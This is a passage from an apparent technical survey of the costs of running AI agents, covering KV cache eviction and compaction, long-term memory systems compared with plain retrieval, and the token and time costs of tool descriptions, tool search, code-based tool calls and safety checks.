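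A service with less memory than that has to choose which caches to remove before they reach the time limit. Arya and colleagues simulated this for the busiest hour, with a tenth of the 47 TB that the active sessions' caches would have taken. The usual rule removes the cache that has gone unused for longest. They compared it with a rule that uses perfect knowledge of future calls to remove the cache that will go unused for longest. A third method compresses the least recently used caches from 16 to 4 bits per number instead of removing them.

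| Rule for Deep Research | Data | Accelerator memory | Calls that recompute their context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep everything | Eight days | 501.8 TB | 4.07% |
| Delete after one idle hour | Eight days | 140.8 TB | 4.53% |
| Delete after 15 idle minutes | Eight days | 97.2 TB | 5.2% |
| Delete the least recently used | Busiest hour | 4.7 TB | 62.9% |
| Delete with perfect foresight | Busiest hour | 4.7 TB | 31.1% |
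| Keep 4-bit copies of the least recently used | Busiest hour | 4.7 TB | 13.6% |

The first call of a session has nothing to reuse, so no rule can bring the last column to zero. In the busiest hour, these first calls account for 5.4 percent.

The 4-bit copies do better than perfect foresight because up to four times as many fit in the same space. Deleting the least recently used caches gives almost the same result, 13.4 percent, if the service has four times as much memory. Perfect foresight does better than the 4-bit copies when memory is only a fiftieth of the hourly peak.

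The simulation somewhat favors the 4-bit method. It leaves out the time needed to convert the copies back and treats the restored copies as exact. Storing the scaling factors that such formats need would raise the figure from 13.6 percent to between 15 and 19 percent. The published quality tests of 4-bit caches used single requests, whereas an agent may reuse a slightly inaccurate cache for dozens of steps.

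The service can also move the copies to ordinary memory. If it sets aside as much ordinary memory for them as accelerator memory, 9.5 percent of calls recompute their context. With twice as much ordinary memory, 5.6 percent do, which is close to the minimum.

A tool call gives the server a good clue to how long the agent will be away. Tiwari, Chugh and colleagues (2026), in *CacheWise*, found that a typical one-line Python command took 0.1 seconds, a type check 10 seconds and a Docker build 22 seconds. Their software uses the tool's name and arguments to predict which agent will return last, and deletes that agent's cache first. It also gives priority to model calls whose caches are already in the accelerator's memory.

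They tested the software by replaying recorded coding sessions with a 32-billion-parameter model on two accelerators. With up to ten sessions at once, memory was sufficient and the software made little difference. With more sessions, it removed caches 2 to 2.6 times less often than standard serving software, and sessions finished up to 3.5 times sooner, not counting the time tools took. A small share of individual calls took longer because the software postponed calls that had little to reuse.

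CacheWise helped much less when the server moved caches to ordinary memory instead of deleting them. With 30 sessions, it made them finish only 1.19 times faster. Choosing the right cache to remove matters most when a wrongly removed cache has to be computed again. A provider with plenty of ordinary memory can use a simpler rule, which fits Arya and colleagues' results.

Even a well-managed cache helps much less if the next call goes to another machine. Large services run many copies of a model, each served from an endpoint that Arya and colleagues call a deployment. In Deep Research, an average of 88.9 percent of the input came from the cache when the next call went to the same deployment, and 29.0 percent when it went to another deployment of the same model in the same region. Such moves were rare, and the sessions that moved may have differed in other ways. But an assistant that uses only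 one model showed a similar drop, from 64.8 to 27.7 percent.

Even with unlimited memory, 20.2 percent of Deep Research calls in the busiest hour would have to recompute their context if deployments could not share caches, compared with 5.4 percent if they could. Sending all of a session's calls to one deployment avoids this, but makes it harder to spread the load evenly. The service can also copy the cache to the deployment that receives the next call.

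A server could also free memory sooner if it were told when a session ends. Chen, Waddington and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Storage View of KV Cache* that idle time is a poor substitute for this information. In a consumer chat service they studied, a five-minute idle limit would have prevented 27 percent of the reuse within sessions, and sessions that had already ended would still have accounted for 51 percent of the cache space, weighted by how long they occupied it.

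They propose that the harness send a signal when a session ends. This is easy for an automated task but harder when a person is using the agent, because they may come back. One Deep Research session in Arya and colleagues' data resumed after 7.9 days.

### Compaction and smaller cuts

The harness can also replace the text with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. Only 7.8 percent of Copilot sessions were compacted, but they were the longest ones and accounted for 44.2 percent of all tokens. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, 18.4 percent of Codex sessions were compacted, compared with 4.5 percent for Claude Code, which had a larger context window.

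Copilot often compacted the context well before the window was full, at a median of 66 percent of its capacity. The median compaction removed 72.8 percent of the input tokens and took 22 percent of the time spent on the user's request. It also made most of the cache useless.

Whether compaction saves money depends on how long the session continues. Suppose the harness compacts the 98,200-token context from the example by Copilot's median amount, to about 26,700 tokens, and leaves the first 10,000 unchanged. If the model has to write all of the other 16,700 tokens as a summary, at five times the price of new input, the compaction costs about as much as 101,000 new input tokens. Each later step costs the equivalent of 7,150 fewer new input tokens, so compaction would pay for itself after about 15 further steps, or sooner with a shorter summary. Near the limit of the context window, compaction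 may be the only way for the agent to continue.

Smaller cuts can easily cost more than they save. Yang and colleagues give a rule for when a deletion pays. Suppose the harness deletes B tokens, T tokens come after them, R steps remain, and a cached token costs a fraction c of a new one. Each remaining step saves cB. But the server has to process the T later tokens again once, which costs an additional (1 − c)T. The deletion therefore pays only if

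R × c × B > (1 − c) × T.

For example, if cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, deleting a 1,000-token test output that is followed by 5,000 other tokens saves the cost of 100 new tokens per step. But the 5,000 tokens must then be reprocessed at full price, which adds a one-time cost equal to 4,500 new tokens. The deletion saves money overall only if the agent has more than 45 steps left.

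A common method called observation masking doesn't take this into account. It keeps the ten latest tool results and replaces each older one with a short placeholder, so the text changes at every step and the server has to reprocess everything after the change. In the 50-step example, the server would reprocess about 18,000 tokens at full price each time. Without masking, reading the whole 98,200-token context from the cache costs as much as processing 9,820 tokens at full price.

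Yang and colleagues tested masking on 201 software problems. With no discount for cached tokens, masking reduced the cost by 19 percent for one model and 25 percent for another. With cached tokens at a tenth of the price, it increased the cost by 116 and 87 percent. When the harness masked old results only if doing so would save money according to the rule above, the agents cost 2 to 3 percent more than with no masking.

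The rule did not save money there because agents often reread what the harness had removed, and some took more steps, whereas the rule assumes that the agent will carry on as before. The method worked better for a model with long runs, averaging 171 steps. It cut that model's cost by 13 percent and raised the share of problems solved by 7.8 percentage points, because fewer runs failed by reaching the context limit.

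Summaries gave mixed results in the same tests. With cached tokens priced at a tenth of the normal rate, summaries raised the cost by 22 and 28 percent for two models. They lowered it by 19 percent for a third, but that model also solved 7.8 percentage points fewer problems. The researchers ran these open models themselves, without extended reasoning, so the results may not carry over to the strongest commercial agents.

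It is also hard to know which parts of its context an agent can do without. Yang and colleagues could identify only 12 percent of the tokens in tool results as out of date. A summary might mention that a test failed but leave out the line number, and the agent would then have to run the test again. The token bill may not reflect the computing used for that second run if the test uses only the developer's laptop.

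The same accounting applies to text that a harness adds to the context to save steps. When Yang and colleagues gave agents a package of relevant code at the start, the agents issued 18 to 34 percent fewer commands for reading and searching. They still cost 33 to 42 percent more, because later steps incurred the cost of the package again, and they did not solve measurably more problems. About 80 percent of the package was code that the agents would never have looked at on their own.

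### Fresh contexts

An agent can split the task among several new contexts instead of shortening one long one. A main agent might give each part to a *subagent*, which starts with an empty history and returns only its result.

Splitting the example's 50 steps into five contexts of ten steps each cuts the total input from 2.7 million tokens to 905,000, because each context stays shorter. The saving is smaller with caching. The bill then falls by about 42 percent if each context processes its 10,000 starting tokens at full price, or by about 52 percent if all five can share a cache of the same instructions.

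But each new context lacks the information gathered in the earlier ones. If the four later contexts each need another 20,000 tokens of explanations and files at the start, the split saves nothing at the unshared price. Splitting works best when the parts need little information from one another, as when searching separate sets of documents.

An agent that works in many short contexts can also reuse less of its input from a cache. Chen and colleagues ran Open Deep Research, in which a supervising agent hands work to several researcher agents, on 50 tasks. The system made an average of 39.5 model calls per task, but at most 20 percent of its input could have come from a cache. A long session in one context can have a much higher cache hit rate and still cost more, because it reads many more tokens.

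An agent can carry its findings into a fresh context by writing them to a file. The file takes very little storage, and only the parts that the agent rereads use tokens in the new context. However, someone has to decide what to save before the old context disappears, and the agent needs a way to find it afterward.

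## What long-term memory costs to build and search

A file of notes is the simplest memory system for an agent. More elaborate systems decide automatically what to save and how to find it again, usually with extra calls to a language model. These calls can process hundreds of times as many tokens as the questions the memory later helps answer.

Without a memory system, an agent has to keep everything in the context, and years of conversation eventually exceed any context window. A history that does fit is slow to process because the server has usually deleted its KV cache by the next session. Models also tend to overlook facts in the middle of a long text. In *Agent Memory*, Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026) asked an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, questions about chat histories of 360,000 tokens. It took about 38 seconds per question with the whole history in the context, and less than 0.1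 seconds with a few facts from a memory system called Mem0. The Mem0 figure excludes the time needed to build its store.

### From a conversation to a stored fact

Suppose a user mentions on 25 May 2023 that she fixed a fence three weeks ago. The memory system receives the conversation in pieces, which may be single messages, blocks of a few thousand tokens or whole sessions. A language model reads each piece and writes short statements, such as "The user fixed the fence on 4 May 2023." A much smaller *embedding model* then turns each statement into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

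Next, the system compares the new statement with what it has already stored. Mem0 looks up the most similar entries and uses the language model to decide whether to add the new fact or to change or delete an old one. A-Mem, which stores linked notes, also uses the model to revise the links and descriptions of neighbouring notes, so one new note can change several old ones.

When the user later asks when she fixed the fence, the system searches for entries whose lists of numbers are similar to the question's. It can also use BM25, a keyword method that ranks texts by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. The harness puts the best matches into the context, and the model answers.

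Plain RAG cuts the original conversation into passages and searches those, skipping the writing and updating. The table shows when each design calls a language model, not counting embedding models.

| Design | Building | Updating | Searching | Answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history in the context | No calls | No calls | No calls | One call that reads everything |
| Plain RAG | No calls | No calls | None, or one to check the results | One call that reads a few passages |
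| Fact stores (Mem0, A-Mem) | Calls for every piece of text | Calls to compare new entries with old ones | None (Mem0) or one (A-Mem) | One call that reads a few entries |
| Graph and trained systems | Calls to extract names and relations, or calls to a specially trained model | From none to most of the total | From none to several | One call that reads a few entries |

*Beyond Memory Construction* (Cai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports how many calls memory systems made to GPT-4.1-mini to build their stores. For every 100,000 tokens of conversation, Mem0 made 48 calls, which processed 295,000 tokens and cost $0.19. A-Mem made 1,415 calls, which processed 2.2 million tokens and cost $0.97. An agent can produce 100,000 tokens of history in a single long task.

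Most of this work is prefill, because the model reads a long piece of text and writes a short entry. In the systems Omri and colleagues measured, output made up a median of 4.6 percent of the tokens used for building. Mem0 makes its calls one after another, since each decision depends on what the store already contains. One user's build therefore kept the accelerator's main arithmetic units only 12 percent busy. Running ten builds at once completed 9.6 times as much work in the same time, so a provider with many users can build such stores much more efficiently than one person with one machine.

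### Eleven memory systems against plain RAG

A store that takes this many resources to build should produce better answers than a search of the original text. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing eleven memory systems with plain RAG on three benchmarks, using three models to answer the questions.

The researchers' version of RAG cuts the history into passages of about 1,000 characters and searches them by keyword and by embedding. A small model then reorders the results by relevance. In a two-round variant, the answering model checks whether the passages are enough and searches once more if they aren't. The researchers let most memory systems retrieve at least as large a share of their stores as one-round RAG did.

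In the LongMemEval-s benchmark, the answer to each question is hidden in a history of about 50 chat sessions, or 115,000 tokens. The table shows selected results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at low reasoning effort, tested on one question for each of 100 histories.

| System | Correct answers | Tokens for building and upkeep, per history | Tokens per question | Building time per history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
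| Full history | 84% | 0 | About 115,000 | None |
| RAG, one round | 82% | 0 | 2,700 | 4 seconds |
| RAG, two rounds | 90% | 0 | 6,500 | 4 seconds |
| A-Mem | 84% | 1.74 million | 4,400 | 70 minutes |
| SimpleMem | 84% | 385,000 | 14,200 | 8 minutes |
| HippoRAG 2 (graph) | 81% | 795,000 | 4,600 | 7 minutes |
| Mem-T (trained) | 78% | 2.32 million | 49,000 | 46 minutes |
| LightMem | 77% | 52,000 | 900 | 9 minutes |

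No memory system scored above 84 percent. Over all 100 histories, ten of the eleven systems used between 38 and 232 million tokens to build and maintain their memories. Two-round RAG used 0.65 million tokens in total, all to answer the questions.

With 100 questions, each percentage point is one question, so small differences mean little. A-Mem and SimpleMem did slightly better than one-round RAG, which suggests that much of two-round RAG's lead comes from the second search. But two-round RAG also came first on the full set of 500 questions with two open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family, beating the best memory system by 1.2 points with the 4-billion-parameter model and by 2 points with the 27-billion-parameter one. Across all benchmarks and models, a memory system beat two-round RAG in 9 of 99 comparisons.

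A store that takes many resources to build could still save resources overall if the agent answers many questions from it. LightMem reads 1,800 fewer tokens per question than one-round RAG, so it breaks even after 29 questions about the same history, though it answers fewer correctly. A-Mem reads more tokens per question than one-round RAG, so it never breaks even. It would need about 830 questions to break even with two-round RAG, but only 16 to break even with reading the full history, if the server has to process the history anew for each question.

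Omri and colleagues found a similar pattern on longer histories with a 32-billion-parameter model. The model answered 47 percent of 300 questions correctly with BM25, 43 percent with A-Mem and 32 percent with Mem0. The whole run used 0.16 kilowatt-hours of accelerator energy with BM25 and 4.1 with A-Mem. Each system could retrieve up to ten entries of any length, which probably favoured BM25 because its entries are passages rather than single facts.

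### How information gets lost or harder to find

He and colleagues use the term "memory tax" for the questions that plain RAG gets right and a memory system gets wrong. Some of these errors arise while the system builds its store, because the model writes each entry before anyone has asked the question that determines which details matter.

In one case, a user wrote that 500 points at a shop called FreshMart earned her a $5 discount, but the system Memory-R2 recorded only that she shopped there because of a "500 points discount offer". When she later asked how large the discount was, the answer was $1. Human annotators compared 500 original messages with the memory entries made from them. MemoryOS had fully preserved 98.4 percent of the messages and Memory-R2 72.6 percent. Memory-R2 had no entry for another 6.6 percent.

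Longer and more varied sessions make such losses worse. When Cai and colleagues joined several LongMemEval sessions into one, Mem0 stored fewer facts and less text overall, and its answers became less accurate.

In other cases the information is in the store but the search misses it. A system may split one message into several entries and retrieve only some of them, bury a fact in a long profile, or reword a fact so that it no longer resembles the question. When He and colleagues gave the answering model exactly the right entries from two systems, MAGMA and LightMem, the scores rose almost to those with the original messages. These two systems had therefore mostly kept the information but failed to find it.

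Search can also get worse as the store fills up with similar but irrelevant entries, even if the store keeps the original text. *MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a year of medical conversations for each of 20 patients, then added about 200 sessions per patient on general health topics and relatives' illnesses. Accuracy with the full history in the context fell from 52 to 39 percent. With BM25 search it fell from 35 to 29 percent, and with embedding search it barely changed, from 42 to 41 percent.

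A simple way to improve a memory system is to have it search the original conversation alongside its own entries and rank the results together. He and colleagues tried this with three systems. With the 27-billion-parameter model, SimpleMem's score on LongMemEval-s rose from 73.6 to 82.8 percent, slightly above the 81.4 percent of two-round RAG. The other two systems gained 3 and 5 points.

### Where memory systems did better

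The memory systems' largest gains over two-round RAG came on MINT-Eval, a benchmark with many similar facts that are easy to confuse, such as successive versions of a file or a wiki page. With GPT-5.6 Luna, RAG scored 34.5 percent, PlugMem 37.8 percent and Mem-T 38.4 percent, so the largest gain was 3.9 points. Keeping the full history in the context scored higher, at 39.7 percent. With the two Qwen models, no memory system gained more than 0.9 points over RAG.

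The processing improved some answers but not all. One user had mentioned two jobs on her farm, one finished three weeks ago and the other two weeks ago. RAG put them in the wrong order, while SimpleMem, which had converted both times to dates, got the order right. Another user had asked the assistant to forget an interest in science documentaries. RAG retrieved that request together with an older recommendation and suggested a science documentary anyway. MAGMA had stored the request as a preference and suggested a comedy. But when asked to forget an interest in antique maps, MAGMA wrote that interest into several new entries and then recommended antique maps.

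A constructed store is well suited to preferences because they often emerge only from many scattered remarks. Cai and colleagues' own system, Threader, keeps the original messages and had the best overall score in their tests. With a small answering model, however, it got only 63 percent of LongMemEval's preference questions right, while MemOS, which extracts memories, got all 30 right. With a stronger model, Threader reached 97 percent, so a capable model can do much of the work of inferring preferences from the original messages when the question arrives.

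Agents can also remember how they carried out earlier tasks. In tests by He and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 61 percent of customer-service tasks without memory and 69 percent with RAG, which put the two most similar past tasks into the context. G-Memory, a system that stores general lessons and condensed records of past tasks, raised this to 78 percent. Both methods used more than two and a half times as many tokens per task as the agent without memory. In a simulated online shop, every kind of memory tested lowered the score.

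A memory system can improve scores only slightly on an easy benchmark. When He and colleagues gave Luna only the messages that contained the answer, it scored 92.8 percent on LongMemEval-s, less than 3 points more than with two-round RAG. On LoCoMo, another common benchmark, they searched only for passages containing the two rarest words of each question, and the 27-billion-parameter model still answered 59 percent correctly. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* that a LoCoMo conversation has only about 20,000 tokens and fits easily into a current model's context. They recommend that developers report how much a memory system improves on the score a model gets when given the full history.

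Real users also ask many simple questions about earlier conversations, so these benchmarks reflect some real use. They are less informative about an agent that must combine hundreds of observations over several months. The *Memory Tax* results come from a fairly small commercial model and two open ones, and stronger models may write better entries.

### How costs grow with the history

Omri and colleagues lengthened one user's history from 64,000 to about a million tokens. Disk use grew roughly in proportion but remained small. At a million tokens, Mem0's store took 12 MB and HippoRAG 2's took 62 MB, while the KV cache of Llama-3.1-8B for the same text would take 131 GB. Search time barely changed, because an index lets the system skip most of the store.

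The number of tokens used for building varied much more. For A-Mem and two systems in which the model manages the store through tools, Letta and MIRIX, it grew faster than the history. The model looks up and assesses existing entries before each addition, so it has more to read as the store grows. If this reading grows in proportion to the store, the total grows with the square of the history's length, as the input does in one long session. Letta's token use rose especially steeply beyond 256,000 tokens of history. BM25 and embedding search used almost no language-model tokens for building at any length.

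Limiting how many old entries the model reads would slow this growth, but the system might then miss an outdated fact. Deleting old entries would also help, but none of the systems does so by default.

Building the memory also takes time after every session. Mem0 and MIRIX typically needed about 10 seconds, and more than 100 for some sessions, while BM25 needed about a millisecond. If the user returns before the system has finished, the agent has to wait or answer without the latest information. The delay matters little for a personal assistant used once a day, but much more for an agent whose sessions follow one another within seconds.

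### Building a store without a language model

*EdgeMem* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds and searches its store without ever calling a language model. The system saves every message word for word. Ordinary language-processing software, running on a desktop processor, marks the names, dates and important words in each message, and the system then files the message under its month, its session and each of those names and words.

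To answer a question, EdgeMem ranks messages with BM25, based on both the message and its session. It adds the messages directly before and after each match, up to a total of 14. It reserves four more places for messages that share a fairly rare name or word with the question or, if the question mentions a month and year, come from around that time. A language model reads the selected messages and writes the answer.

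EdgeMem took 1.8 minutes to build its memory store from LoCoMo's ten conversations. Six other memory systems took between 17 minutes and 10 hours, and used between 0.46 million and 11.8 million tokens. EdgeMem's searches nearly always took less than 11 milliseconds. It used about 1,000 tokens per answer, compared with 41,000 for CompassMem, the most accurate of the other six.

When GPT-4o-mini answered questions with the same instructions for both systems, EdgeMem scored 61.0 percent and CompassMem scored 58.7 percent. When each system used its own instructions, EdgeMem, CompassMem and a third system were statistically tied. EdgeMem's instructions require the model to state when the conversation contains no answer. The model gave that response to 93 percent of the unanswerable questions, but also to 28 percent of the answerable ones.

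Most of EdgeMem's advantage over a simple keyword search comes from reading more of the surrounding conversation. A BM25 keyword search of single messages scored 49.7 percent. Adding the session and neighbouring messages raised the score to 58.2 percent, adding shared names and words raised it to 60.4, and adding dates raised it to 61.0. Cui and colleagues did not compare EdgeMem with the kind of RAG used in *Memory Tax*, which combines keywords, embeddings and reranking, so it is unclear whether EdgeMem's more elaborate filing works better.

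### Memory for a minimal-resource agent

These results suggest that an agent on modest hardware should start by saving the original text and searching it. The text takes little disk space, and the search needs only an ordinary processor or a very small model. When He and colleagues replaced their 600-million-parameter embedding model with one of about 20 million parameters, the score of one-round RAG on LongMemEval-s fell only from 77.6 to 74.6 percent. Keyword search alone, without reranking, scored 68.2 percent.

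Search also reduces the memory the language model needs. Llama-3.1-8B's KV cache would take about 0.35 GB for the 2,700 tokens that one-round RAG uses per question, compared with about 15 GB for the whole history.

A constructed store may still be worthwhile for preferences or for lessons from past tasks. The agent can build it while the device is idle, but a small model may not write reliable entries. Jiang and colleagues found that the share of memory operations with formatting errors in the memory system Nemori rose from 18 percent with GPT-4o-mini to 30 percent with a 3-billion-parameter model. Omri and colleagues found that MIRIX failed completely when a 1.7-billion-parameter model built its store, because the model could not produce valid tool calls. GraphRAG, which extracts names and relations in a fixed procedure, worked about as well with that model as with GPT-4o-mini. If the agent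 keeps the original conversations, it can search them when an entry is missing, or rebuild the store later with a better model.

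## The tokens, computers and time that tools need

A tool call uses resources at four points. The tool's description takes up tokens in the context, the model writes a request, the harness checks the request and carries it out, and the result comes back as more tokens. Suppose a coding agent runs a project's tests. At the Opus prices of June 2026, a 200-token command costs $0.005 to write. The tests then run for ten seconds on the developer's laptop. Their 1,500 tokens of output cost $0.0075 when the model first processes them, and another $0.03 in total if 40 later steps read them from the cache.

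That one tool's description may be only a few hundred tokens long, which hardly matters. But many agents have dozens or hundreds of tools, and a simple harness sends all their descriptions with every call.

### Tool descriptions

A tool's description consists of its name, a short explanation and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. Developers often connect tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers the tools of one service, such as Slack or GitHub, in a form that any compatible agent can use.

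The tool descriptions for five common servers take up about 55,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*. Tests of tool search have used hundreds of tools. Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, listed 257 from 28 real servers, and *Cartograph* (2026) used a collection of 374. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexMCP*, built 315, many of them for simulated applications such as a shop and a messaging service.

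| Tool list | Tools | Tokens | Tokens per tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slack server (Anthropic) | 11 | 21,000 | 1,900 |
| GitHub server (Anthropic) | 35 | 26,000 | 740 |
| Five servers, including these two (Anthropic) | 58 | 55,000 | 950 |
| 28 real servers (Zhang) | 257 | 59,278 | 230 |
| *Cartograph* | 374 | 38,250 | 100 |
| *ComplexMCP* | 315 | 29,964 | 95 |

A Slack tool takes 20 times as many tokens as one in *ComplexMCP*, so the number of tools is a poor measure of how many tokens they take. The counts use different tokenizers, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

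Adding the five servers to the 50-step task from the section on growing contexts would cost about $1.62 at Opus prices, even with caching. Without them, the task's input costs $1.79. On a laptop, the problem is memory, because Llama-3.1-8B's KV cache for 55,000 tokens takes 7.2 GB, more than the model's weights at 4 bits.

Tool descriptions account for an even larger share of the cost in short tasks. In Li and colleagues' tests, an agent using Google's Gemini 3 Flash made about 12 model calls per task, wrote 901 tokens and received 1,750 from its tools. It also read the 30,000-token list of tool descriptions on every call. At the paper's price ratios, the list accounts for nearly 90 percent of the cost.

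### Searching for tools on demand

With *tool search*, the harness leaves most tool descriptions out of the context and gives the model a tool for finding them. The model writes a query such as "github", and the harness adds the few best matches to the end of the context. The beginning stays the same, so the server can keep using its cache. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this reduces the context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700, including the descriptions found. The reduction grows with the number of tools. Microsoft's *Tool search* reports that Microsoft's version used over 60 percent fewer tokens with 50 tools and over 97 percent fewer with 1,000.

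*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, traces the method's quick spread from Claude Code to Codex, Hermes and OpenCode. Hermes uses the method only when the descriptions from MCP servers and plug-ins would fill more than a tenth of the context window. Claude Code now uses it by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), but still loads every tool at the start with older models and in some installations.

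A search can also miss the tool that the agent needs, and the evidence on accuracy conflicts. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, tool search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49 to 74 percent and that of Opus 4.5 from 79.5 to 88.1 percent. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a page of its current documentation, explains that Claude chooses tools less accurately when it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. But Li and colleagues tested the same Opus 4 on 47 tasks, three times each, and found that searching made it much worse:

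| Tools available to the agent | Tasks solved, Gemini 3 Flash | Tasks solved, Claude Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All tools in the context | 55% | 42% |
| Agent searches whenever it needs a tool | 37% | 26% |
| 60 tools selected at the start | 28% | 25% |
| 30 tools selected at the start | 13% | 11% |

The likely reason is that many of these tools depend on one another. To send a message, the agent may first have to turn on a network accelerator, look up the recipient's ID and lift a block. The descriptions of those tools do not resemble a query about sending messages, so the search leaves them out. A shorter list could also do little to reduce confusion, because neither model lost much accuracy when the researchers added hundreds of irrelevant tools to its context. Anthropic used different tasks and search methods and gives few details of its tests.

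Search still made each attempt much cheaper. At the paper's price ratios, an attempt by Gemini 3 Flash cost roughly a sixth as much when the agent searched for tools itself. The cost per solved task fell less, to about a quarter, because the agent solved fewer tasks.

Zhang measured how often a search finds every tool a task needs. The 345 requests in one of his tests needed a median of six tools each. Keyword search never returned the full set among its first 16 results, and embedding search did so for at most 6 percent of requests. COLT, a search model that Zhang trained on 90 labelled requests for the same tools, found the full set 33 percent of the time. AnyTool, which has a language model search through categories of tools, found it 30 percent of the time, but took a median of 31 model calls and about five minutes per request.

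Zhang gave an agent the 16 tools that COLT ranked highest for each of 60 tasks. The agent solved all 21 tasks for which those 16 included every tool needed, but only 2 of the other 39. When given exactly the right tools, it solved 26 of those 39, so missing tools explain most of the failures. This agent had a fixed set of tools, but an agent with tool search can search again when it notices that one is missing.

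Even a request for a single tool can fail if the list is very long. Arcade.dev, a company that sells tools for agents, tested an early version of Anthropic's tool search on 4,027 tools. The search found the right tool for 14 or 16 of 25 everyday requests, depending on the search mode, and missed Gmail's tool for sending email. The scoring was strict and counted a very similar YouTube search tool as a miss.

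Better tool descriptions improve accuracy. Microsoft lets developers add search terms that the model never sees, such as "dashboard" or "report" for a tool that runs database queries. With these terms, accuracy came within about 4 percent of that with the full list. Both companies also recommend keeping the most frequently used tools in the context and searching only for the rest.

### Calling tools from a program

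Normally the model writes one request, or a few at once, and every result goes into the context. It can instead write a short program that calls the tools, processes their results in a sandbox and returns only what the model needs.

Anthropic gives the example of a manager who asks which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary tool calls, the model receives more than 2,000 expense entries and has to add them up itself, whereas a program can do the addition and return only the names of the two or three people who overspent. Using programs this way reduced average use from 43,588 tokens to 27,297 across a set of complex research tasks.

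The saving is largest when the agent only has to move text from one place to another. In an earlier post on code execution, Anthropic describes an agent that copies the transcript of a two-hour meeting from Google Drive into Salesforce, a customer database. The model reads the transcript as a tool result and then writes it out again in the next request, which could add 50,000 tokens. If half of these are output, writing them costs about $0.63 at Opus prices and takes more than five minutes at 74 tokens per second, the speed that Zhu and colleagues estimated for Codex with a short context. A program can copy the transcript without passing it through the model. Anthropic puts the total reduction at 98.7 percent, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, but this is an illustration in which the agent also avoids loading many tool descriptions.

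Independent tests support the direction of these results. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 34 tasks with three older OpenAI models. Programs used fewer tokens and less time with every model, and most tasks took one program run instead of dozens of separate steps. The quality of the work was similar in most cases, but programs did worse on some tasks involving three servers, where the model had left out a necessary branch. With ordinary calls, the model could change course after each result. Programs are therefore better suited to calculations and fixed sequences than to tasks such as judging which of several articles is relevant.

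The model also has to write working code. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 309 requests, scoring whether each model called the right tools with the right inputs. Eleven did at least as well when they wrote programs to call the tools as when they made ordinary calls. The other three, all from OpenAI, lost 20 to 27 percentage points because they wrote line breaks incorrectly, which crashed their programs. GPT-5-nano, one of the smallest models tested, did not have this problem, so size alone does not predict it.

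Running programs that a model has written requires a secure sandbox with resource limits and monitoring, which ordinary tool calls may not need. A developer whose agent mostly makes single, short calls would have to set up and maintain this sandbox without saving many tokens.

### Checks and the "control-plane tax"

Checking a request against a fixed rule, such as a list of forbidden commands, takes almost no computation. Some harnesses also have a language model judge whether an action is safe.

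*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed one day's records from three deployed agents, covering 178,799 sessions. In the 35,037 sessions of a coding agent, safety checks and checks for agents stuck in a loop together took 2,684 model calls and 6.5 million input tokens. At Opus prices, these checks would cost about $34, or a tenth of a cent per session. The cost per session is low partly because the harness made fewer than one such call per ten sessions. Each call would cost about 1.3 cents, so checking every tool call this way would add nearly a fifth to the price of a median step in Zhu and colleagues' logs. That may be a reasonable price for overseeing agents at each tool call.

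These checks are part of what Chang and colleagues call the *control-plane tax*, the resources spent running the agent's loop rather than doing the task. Other parts are much larger. The coding agent compacted its context 3,170 times that day. An average compaction took 156 seconds and used 176,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens. In total, compaction used 86 times as many input tokens as the checks. The service also deleted caches after five idle minutes. This happened at least once in 59.4 percent of sessions, and reprocessing the previously cached text accounted for 31.5 percent of the estimated cost of all sessions.

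Tools also take up space in the context. Chang and colleagues followed one session through 261 steps. In the first step, tool descriptions and other standing instructions made up 99.7 percent of the input. In the last step, the history, mostly tool calls and results, made up 84.3 percent, and the model processed 166,721 tokens to write 151. Tool search therefore saves a larger share of the input in short sessions, while shortening tool results matters more in long ones.

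### Trimming results

The harness can shorten a result before it enters the context, since deleting it later would disrupt the cache. Chang and colleagues gave a web-browsing agent each page either as an accessibility tree, which is a compact outline of the text and buttons, or as that outline together with the page's code and a screenshot. With the fuller version, the agent used 4.8 times as many input tokens per step, and the model's share of the total time rose from 47 to 62 percent.

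A program can trim results more precisely, for example by returning five matching rows of a 10,000-row spreadsheet. But the agent may later need something the harness cut. Chang and colleagues suggest storing the full result outside the context and giving the model a reference to it, so that it can look up the missing detail without running the tool again. This uses some disk space and occasionally requires one more call.

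### Time, memory and processors for running tools

Chang and colleagues built AgentSysBench, a set of ten agent applications instrumented to record the time and resources each part uses. In five of the ten, the parts other than the language model took about as much time as the model or more. An agent operating a simulated desktop spent over 70 percent of its time waiting for the desktop, and an agent doing machine-learning research spent 90 percent of its time running experiments.

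When the model gets faster, such agents speed up by a smaller factor. In a research assistant called Open Deep Research, the researchers replaced the model that wrote and summarised reports with one that produced tokens 2.4 times as fast. The total time for a set of tasks fell from 14.0 hours to 10.0 (29 percent). With the faster model, converting documents into embeddings took the largest share of the time.

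The slowest part also changes from task to task. When Claude Code answered questions about films or worked with databases, the model took up to 90 percent of the time. On tasks involving maps or Wikipedia, tools took up to 84 percent. Within a single coding task, the slowest command (installing a software package) took 171 times as long as the fastest (editing some text).

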